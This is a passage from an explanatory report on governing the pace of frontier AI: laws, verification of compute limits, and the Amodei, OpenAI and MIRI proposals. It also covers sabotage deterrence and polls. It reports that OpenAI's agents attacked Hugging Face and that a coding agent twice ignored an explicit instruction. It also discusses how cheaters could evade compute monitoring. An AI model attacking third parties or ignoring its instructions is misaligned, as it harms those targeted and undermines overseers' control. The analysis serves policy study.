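| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | A voluntary declaration, mainly on access and economic benefits |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and yearly meetings |
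| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China and countries that join it, many of them developing | Cooperation on open-source models |

As the summits grew, they focused less on how fast AI should be developed. Bletchley was about the most dangerous models, while Delhi was largely about who would benefit from AI. The larger summits include countries that bear the risk without having a developer of their own, but many of these countries want more AI sooner.

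The UN panel could still affect the race indirectly. In the climate experiments, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold for disaster was, so a trusted scientific estimate might help governments cooperate. But the United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them, 117 to 2, in February 2026.

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization on July 29, 2026, according to The Brussels Times, which describes the organization as partly a business opportunity for China. Developing countries that build their services on free Chinese models may later buy Chinese computing and support. An organization that spreads open models would struggle to restrain them, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

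European leaders have been the most willing to endorse a slower pace. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed one on September 16, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. Europe would give up less by slowing down than the United States or China would, because the leading developers are outside Europe.

### Laws that bind every developer in a market

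Unlike a summit, a law can bind all the rivals selling in one market. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on sale before August 2025.

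A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance goes further. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest European rules come to restraining development, but each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use over 10²⁶ calculations to train a model must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

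New York's law, in force from January 1, 2027, is similar to California's but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Its first version would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped that ban, the only clause that could have stopped a launch, when they brought the law closer to California's. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

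The reporting deadlines limit how quickly Washington could warn Beijing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. According to its incident report, OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If it had then used all of the 15 days California allows for reporting, a warning could have reached China more than three weeks after the attack. By then, a government under attack from unknown software might already have decided whom to blame.

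Penalties differ even more than deadlines. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. A new version of China's AI safety framework, published on September 14, supports sharing information about risks and working with other countries on testing. The Indian Express reports that officials have discussed with companies whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such restrictions could slow the spread of dangerous abilities without slowing their development.

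Required tests take time, and having to fix a fault before release causes further delay. But a developer can keep a model out of Europe, use it at home to build the next one, and meet California's requirements by describing what it is doing. The closest an American authority has come to holding back a frontier model was a federal order that denied foreigners access to Anthropic's Mythos for 18 days in June, and that order didn't restrict training either.

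### Washington after the elections

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. An auditor could help rivals trust each other by telling them whether a company keeps its safety promises, but the accord doesn't require any company to promise to develop AI more slowly.

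Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections in November, and the new Congress meets in January. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says that "it can't wait until 2027".

Congress has mostly argued about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the department considered too burdensome. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national rule would suit companies that dislike following several sets of requirements, but a weak one that overrode state laws would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

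Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A national limit on the pace of AI development would therefore require either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

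## Whether a limit could be verified and enforced

Rivals will accept a limit on AI only if they can find out when someone breaks it. Within one country, a regulator can demand documents and send inspectors to a company's offices. An agreement between the United States and China would require each government to let the other examine companies it considers vital to its own security.

### Why most proposals limit computing power

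Training a frontier model takes chips, data and ideas. People can copy data and ideas in seconds and keep them on a single disk. Chips are easier to control because a factory has to make each one and a data center has to house, power and cool it.

Advanced AI chips also have few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. China makes AI chips too, but fewer and less powerful ones.

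Developers now use about 10²⁷ calculations to train a frontier model, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article hostile to Amodei. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. Training such a model in three months would take about 320,000 H100s and 450 megawatts of electricity, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips reduce both numbers, but such a site would still be hard to hide.

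Compute is only a rough guide to danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors could prove a developer had stayed under a compute limit and still not know whether the limit made anyone safer.

### Checking a limit, step by step

Baker and colleagues, three of whom work at RAND, reviewed earlier proposals and interviewed 18 experts for a paper that has not been peer reviewed. They ask what it would take to catch a government determined to cheat, and they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100 chips running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

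Each developer would first declare which chips it has, where they are and which large jobs they run. To protect its secrets, it could hand over a digital fingerprint of each model and dataset instead of the files themselves. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer couldn't later swap in a different file unnoticed. Fingerprinting is ordinary technology, but there is no international register of AI chips.

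Inspectors would compare the number of chips declared with the number made and sold. Manufacturers keep sales records and the United States licenses some exports, but smuggling and resale leave some chips untracked. If the world had 20 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 200,000 could train a model of today's largest size in under five months.

Software can also help verify where a chip is. In late 2025 Nvidia built an optional program that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with the company's servers. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so if the chip's reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server's message, the chip must be less than 500 kilometers away. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. According to thezvi, it is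 one of three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass.

Satellites can already photograph large data centers, and intelligence agencies can look for unusual power use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because the images show that a building exists but not what its chips are doing. Smaller groups of chips spread over many ordinary buildings would be harder to find.

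Checking what the chips did is the least developed step. There are three ways to try it:

- **Features inside the chip.** Many chips already refuse to start unapproved software, and some encrypt their work so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Similar features could record what a chip did. But neither government would readily trust a chip that the other side had designed, and engineers don't yet have a reliable way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.
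- **Taps on the network.** Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. A device on the cables could check whether that traffic fits the declared job. Engineers might be able to add taps to existing data centers, but they still have to design suitable ones or find existing devices that would do.
- **Power meters and repeated work.** Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared training and use power readings to look for work that the developer left out.

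Yonadav Shavit described an early version of the third method in 2023. It would work roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model and gives inspectors their fingerprints.
2. Inspectors pick some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
3. They repeat the training for those intervals on a small cluster that both sides guard.
4. They check that each result matches the next snapshot.
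5. They compare the power that the site used with the power that the declared work should have needed.

Random checks can catch false records even when they are rare. If 2 percent of the intervals were false, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. But reruns of honestly reported intervals don't match the originals perfectly, because chips can round numbers in a different order each time. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to stay within them. Power readings are also imprecise. At a site with 320,000 chips, a 5 percent error in the estimate could hide the work of 16,000 chips.

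Inspectors could also visit sites and interview staff, which needs no new technology. Anthropic and OpenAI already let in embedded evaluators, who are meant to check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei put it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both companies chose to do so, but a government would be much more reluctant to admit a rival's inspectors, who might steal a model or its training methods. Arms inspectors have also been better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones.

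Whistleblowers could report what inspectors miss. California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess the most serious risks, and since August 2026 European whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. Neither law would do much to protect an engineer who told foreigners that the engineer's own government was breaking a treaty. Baker and colleagues therefore list protecting whistleblowers from the state as one of the problems to solve.

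A secret should be harder to keep when more people share it. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. But colleagues don't decide independently, and fear can silence all of them at once. The Soviet germ-weapons program stayed secret for a long time even though it was huge and many people knew about it.

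### How far the checks can be trusted

Baker and colleagues group the methods for verifying a limit into six layers: chip features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several would make up for each other's weaknesses. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and all six worked independently, at least one would catch it about 98 percent of the time.

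More layers also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged an honest developer 5 percent of the time, at least one of the six would do so 26 percent of the time. Governments would need to agree in advance how to handle ambiguous evidence, for example by asking for a second inspection before punishing anyone.

Only the verification methods that rely on people are close to ready. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that they expected states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues still saw a need to speed up work on verification between parties that distrust each other, and they urged the US government to do so in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Pilot projects inside willing companies would be a cheap way to learn which methods fail.

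Better verification could also give China a reason to take part. The United States now restricts chip exports to whole countries because it can't see how buyers use the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how chips were used, it might allow more sales. China could then get chips in exchange for accepting inspections, which would partly answer its complaint that pacing would freeze the American lead. But the United States would have to trust the inspections enough to give up its strongest means of pressure.

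### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, training that takes *C* calculations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. After two years, the same capability would need one ninth of the compute with a threefold yearly gain, or one thirty-sixth with a sixfold gain.

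The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to match, within three months, a model trained with 10²⁷ calculations.

| Years from now | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 chips | 320,000 chips |
| 1 | 107,000 | 54,000 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 8,900 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 250 |

Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for projects with thousands of chips. A secret project with 5,000 chips could match today's frontier in a little under four years at the threefold rate, or a little over two at the sixfold rate. A limit that inspectors could enforce today might therefore become unenforceable before safety researchers had finished their work.

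The threefold figure is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 5.3. Sixfold is above that range, but AI systems now help with the research. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest advance.

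The table may exaggerate what a small hidden project could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of past algorithmic progress came from methods that help large training runs more than small ones. A hidden project with a few thousand chips would therefore benefit less from such methods than a legal developer with hundreds of thousands.

Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up. To hold capability steady against a threefold annual gain, they would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, and nobody knows the true rate in advance. A falling limit would also apply to a growing number of ordinary companies. It would fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ in just over six years, or in under four at the sixfold rate.

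The same problem underlies a dispute over Anthropic's lobbying. Hot Air complains that sample legislation the company circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ calculations, only 1 percent of what the largest models now use. Such a rule could burden companies far behind the frontier. But if training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match today's frontier with 10²⁵ calculations in about four years, which is some reason to set a compute threshold low. It may be best to use a low threshold to require a safety test, and to base any ban on the test's results.

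### Open models and small experiments

A limit on new training would not affect models that people have already downloaded. According to Hot Air, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Epoch AI's finding that open models trail by four months suggests a larger gap. Either way, a limit that took effect now would leave people worldwide with models not far behind the best.

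Owners of an open-weight model can improve it further with much less compute than the original training took. They can also get better answers by letting the model reason for longer, which takes compute but no training. A treaty that counted only the calculations in the first stage of training would miss both. Inspectors could monitor large clusters that run models as well as those that train them, but they couldn't monitor every office with a few dozen chips.

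Researchers can also test many new ideas on small models and publish the results. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions posted a plan for reaching recursive self-improvement in five stages. A limit on large training runs could stop someone from carrying out the last stages, but they could still work out how to do it.

Some treaty proposals would forbid certain kinds of research. Governments would then have to decide which ideas were dangerous and monitor what scientists wrote and said. Such a ban would be easier to abuse than a limit based on counting chips, and harder for rival governments to check.

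### Amodei's proposed law

In his essay of November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law for American developers. It would require them to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

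A developer would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen it. If AI systems could build their successors in a week, there could be 52 generations in a year without a wait, about five with a 60-day wait, and about four with a 90-day wait.

Chip counts and power meters would do little to help enforce the wait, because a model uses the same chips whether it is helping a customer or designing its successor. Evaluators would need to see who had used the model and for what, and to judge which work fell under the exceptions for safety and security. Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's own 14-day version of the rule to written instructions for coding agents, and reports that one of the blogger's agents twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. A technical block that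 kept capability researchers from using the new model would be more convincing than an instruction not to use it.

Amodei considered two ways to slow frontier AI development. A law could limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, or it could block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. Hot Air reports that he names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Better algorithms don't weaken a capability threshold, but a developer may not know that a model has crossed it until after training.

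Unlike weaker plans, this one would give regulators the power to block a model. Under another American framework, CAISI would have to test each model before release but couldn't block it, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that such a rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei's regulators could block internal training and use as well as sales. They would need even more expertise, and companies could challenge their decisions.

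Complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. But thezvi doubts that risk reports and tests would have much effect, because a company could write a report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. Hot Air worries instead that the private evaluators would come from a small movement with close ties to Anthropic. That is a reason to have the government pick and pay the evaluators, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's motives.

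The law would not affect AI training in China. It might keep a Chinese model from being sold in the United States, but Americans could still download an open one.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. For the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor what their models were doing.

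OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the *N* tokens that actually follow the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means it is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

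Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so it could show how fast the most advanced models are improving. But it also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1/4,096. If the first splits it into six tokens and the second into four, their perplexities are 4 and 8, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Developers could avoid this by measuring per character on the same secret test text.

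Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admitted that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token, though those models were not superintelligent.

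Still, OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores over time, and Amodei welcomed this as a step toward a common measure. If other developers did the same, each would know more about its rivals' progress. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

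### A treaty that stops the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it soon, wants much stricter rules. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a thousandth of what the largest models now take, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². People could keep using safe existing models.

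Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in declared facilities. At the training speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, so a violator would need a much larger hidden cluster. The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The research ban would slow the algorithmic gains that weaken a compute limit, but it would bring the difficulties of policing ideas.

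| Proposal | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal law | Use of new models to build stronger ones; models without adequate safeguards | Congress and an agency | The agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The agency can block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | How far AI exceeds people | Shared standards among developers | Not specified | Not specified |
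| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | Member states | An international body and members' intelligence agencies | Pressure from other members, up to sabotage or force |

MIRI's treaty has the clearest limit and the strongest enforcement, but it would require the most from governments, which have so far refused much weaker commitments. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Amodei's law needs only one government but would slow the race less. A third approach is a domestic ban, and Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Like Amodei's law, a ban in one country would not bind rivals abroad, and regulators would have to recognize a superintelligent system before anyone finished building it.

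### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States might also restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI. If one tried, others would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training, then attack power supplies or the data centers themselves. On this view, the threat of sabotage would keep any state from trying.

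Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note that *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also describes how threats to data centers might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. In these plans, the threat replaces a world authority that could punish cheating.

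Under nuclear deterrence, a country can retaliate after an attack, and everyone will know that the attack happened. Sabotage, by contrast, has to succeed before the rival finishes its system, so the saboteur must notice the danger in time and correctly judge how close the rival is. Progress that comes from better algorithms may leave no visible sign. A state could also copy a finished model to other places, and destroying the data center that trained it would then achieve little.

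The threat of sabotage also has to outweigh the expected gain from the project. Suppose a state gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *K* if the project is sabotaged. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, the state gives up the project when *qK* > (1 − *q*)*G*, or when *q* is above *G*/(*G* + *K*). If the gain is twice the loss, *q* must be above about 67 percent, and if it is ten times the loss, *q* must be above about 91 percent. Deterrence is therefore weakest when a state expects to gain the most from superintelligence.

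A state can also make sabotage harder by spreading out its data centers or building them underground, but its rivals might then strike before these defenses were ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on which actions would justify which response, and to build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a strike on Chinese or American soil would be an act of war between nuclear powers, and a leader might doubt that the other side would risk war over a training run. If both sides doubted it, the threat would deter neither, and war could follow if one of them was wrong.

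Mistaken attacks are likely when violations are rare. Suppose that intelligence agencies watch 1,000 data centers, 50 of which hide a forbidden project. The agencies raise the alarm at 90 percent of those 50, but also at 10 percent of the other 950. That makes 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If every alarm led to an attack, about two out of three attacks would hit a site with no forbidden project. Inspections would reduce false alarms but, as with the Baruch Plan, would also give a possible attacker a list of targets.

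## Surveys, petitions and local opposition

A treaty, a ban or a law like Amodei's would need politicians to act, and they are more likely to act if voters want them to. Most Americans say they want AI development to slow down, but it is less clear what they would give up for that.

### What Americans say about the pace

In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, a polling group, asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In that poll, 64 percent said too fast and 8 percent said too slow, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, at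 76 percent to 54 percent. The two polls can't show whether the summer's attacks changed anyone's mind, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure.

Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults directly about an AI slowdown in a poll that ended on September 20. Fifty-five percent said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. The other third weren't sure or didn't answer.

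People's reasons for worrying differ. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults which dangers they considered a high risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 percent chose the hacking of secure systems, 65 percent the loss of many jobs and 33 percent human extinction. A pause that gave researchers time to make AI controllable would do little for people who mainly fear losing their jobs, and they might still object to a model that every safety researcher had approved.

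### The 64 percent who want proof of safety

The best-known finding on superintelligence comes from a fall 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI ever, or at least until it is proven safe and controllable. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that 30 percent chose "never", so about 34 percent would accept it once it was safe. In answer to a separate question, 64 percent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI.

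Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans in which 63 percent said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. When a poll two years later included "once it is safe" among the possible answers, less than half as many wanted to rule it out forever. Some opinions may have changed in between, but many people who say they want to prevent superintelligence probably mean a dangerous one.

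Respondents in the 2025 survey also considered the dangers before they answered. They read that companies intend to build superhuman AI, that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks, and they rated lists of benefits and risks. This is a reasonable way to ask about an unfamiliar subject, but the result describes the opinions of people who have just read a briefing on it.

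Supporters of a ban have overstated the result. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but about 11 percent were content with normal business development, and others took no clear side. Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64 percent, but the May 2023 poll they cite was on a different question. It found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

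Among people who knew most about what AI can already do, 72 percent opposed superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of those who knew least. But Bryson Gillette found less caution among people who called themselves experts or worked in AI. Just over half of the AI workers supported unrestricted development.

### Losing to China, and other costs

Several polls have asked people whether they would choose caution on AI despite a possible downside. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters in which the downside involved China. In a Gallup survey and the poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), the downside was slower progress.

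| Poll | The cautious answer | The fast answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Make sure AI is safe and responsible | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
| Fox News | Develop carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
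| Axios | Go slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later | Go quickly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |

Support persists when a question mentions China, but these polls can't show how much the mention reduces it, because the questions differ in other ways too. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention China to only one half. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a suggestive earlier experiment with poll wording, in which 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. When the question gave more detail, support for slowing down stayed at 72 percent, but support for speeding up rose to 15 percent.

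The table also has no question about whether the United States should slow down if China doesn't, the choice politicians say they face. Americans seem to want both restraint and a lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most thought the country must develop AI faster than China, yet would rather slow development than stop it. Both wishes fit Amodei's plan to slow down by about as much as the lead allows, but fit a longer unilateral pause much less well.

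When asked to rate priorities separately, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These ratings don't show whether people would give up one goal for the other.

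The tradeoffs in these questions are also mild. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast will see slower development as a benefit, so Gallup's question involves no sacrifice for that person. Pollsters didn't ask whether people would accept a real financial loss, such as a fall in their savings. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4 percent in a day after Democrats won the midterm elections in November, because investors feared more scrutiny of data centers and slower expansion. A household with $100,000 in a fund tracking the index lost $4,400, at least on paper.

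Public opinion outside the United States also matters. An Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The question wasn't about the pace of AI development, and online samples in China include too many educated city dwellers. Still, the result gives little reason to think that public pressure would push the Chinese government toward a slowdown, even if its leaders were as sensitive to that pressure as elected ones.

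### Whether worry turns into votes

Weakly held opinions won't have much effect on an election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that voters were wary of AI but didn't rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. They also had no obvious party to choose. In the October poll, 26 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 19 percent Republicans, and 49 percent trusted neither.

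The AI industry seems to have noticed the public mood. The two largest networks of political committees funded by AI money spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept, whose analysis HR NEWS summarizes, thinks they pulled back once they saw how unpopular AI and its data centers were. If so, public opinion weakened the campaign against regulation, but that is still far from passing a law that slows AI developers down. Trump still opposes a slowdown, although two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI.

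Politicians could cite recent polls in support of quite different AI bills. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of 1,007 likely voters polled in June 2026 favored measures to make AI safe to deploy over either an outright ban or no rules at all. An earlier poll, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), found that 67 percent of 1,509 adults favored pausing work on AI that outperforms people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, while 16 percent opposed it.

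### What AI researchers think

Researchers are more divided than the public. More than 2,700 researchers answered the survey that Roussel and colleagues used for their risk estimate. They did not agree on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though many took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Roussel and colleagues also cite an older survey in which respondents put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent.

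In a newer, much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report. Even if Cybernews had picked the researchers at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent.

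About 64 percent of the same researchers found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 49 percent expected AI's long-term effect to be good and 29 percent expected it to be bad. These answers are compatible, because a person can believe that AI will probably turn out well and also that it might turn out terribly. That person might favor a short delay for safety work and oppose a long one, a distinction that a single question about slowing down would miss.

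Researchers understand the technology better than the public does, but their careers depend on it. They also have no special expertise in what a rival government would do if the United States slowed down.

### Two petitions

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't pause. The signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* counts more than 33,700 signatures and calls the signers experts, but anyone could sign online.

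No leading developer announced a pause. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were up. The request also favored OpenAI's rivals. No other company had publicly released a model as good as GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to stop while the others could keep training until they caught up.

Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but didn't call for them to stop anything.

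Roussel and colleagues credit such warnings with prompting rapid political action. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government in October 2023, the Bletchley Park summit followed in November, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. The warnings may well have helped, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity had also given governments reason to pay attention. None of these measures limited the pace of development, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

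The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". This was narrower than the institute's earlier demand, as current models could stay on the market, but it could last much longer. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, and this time the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many people from outside the field signed too.

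The second condition would give the public a say that a pact between companies or governments would not. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public had consented. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, objected that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a fair objection to a national ban, but it wouldn't apply if China joined.

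No government has adopted the prohibition. Members of Congress have since proposed a ban on superintelligence, and in July 2026 AI company employees asked for tools to slow development. It is hard to tell how much a petition influenced either, partly because the attack on Hugging Face came between the statement and the employees' appeal.

### Data centers as a brake

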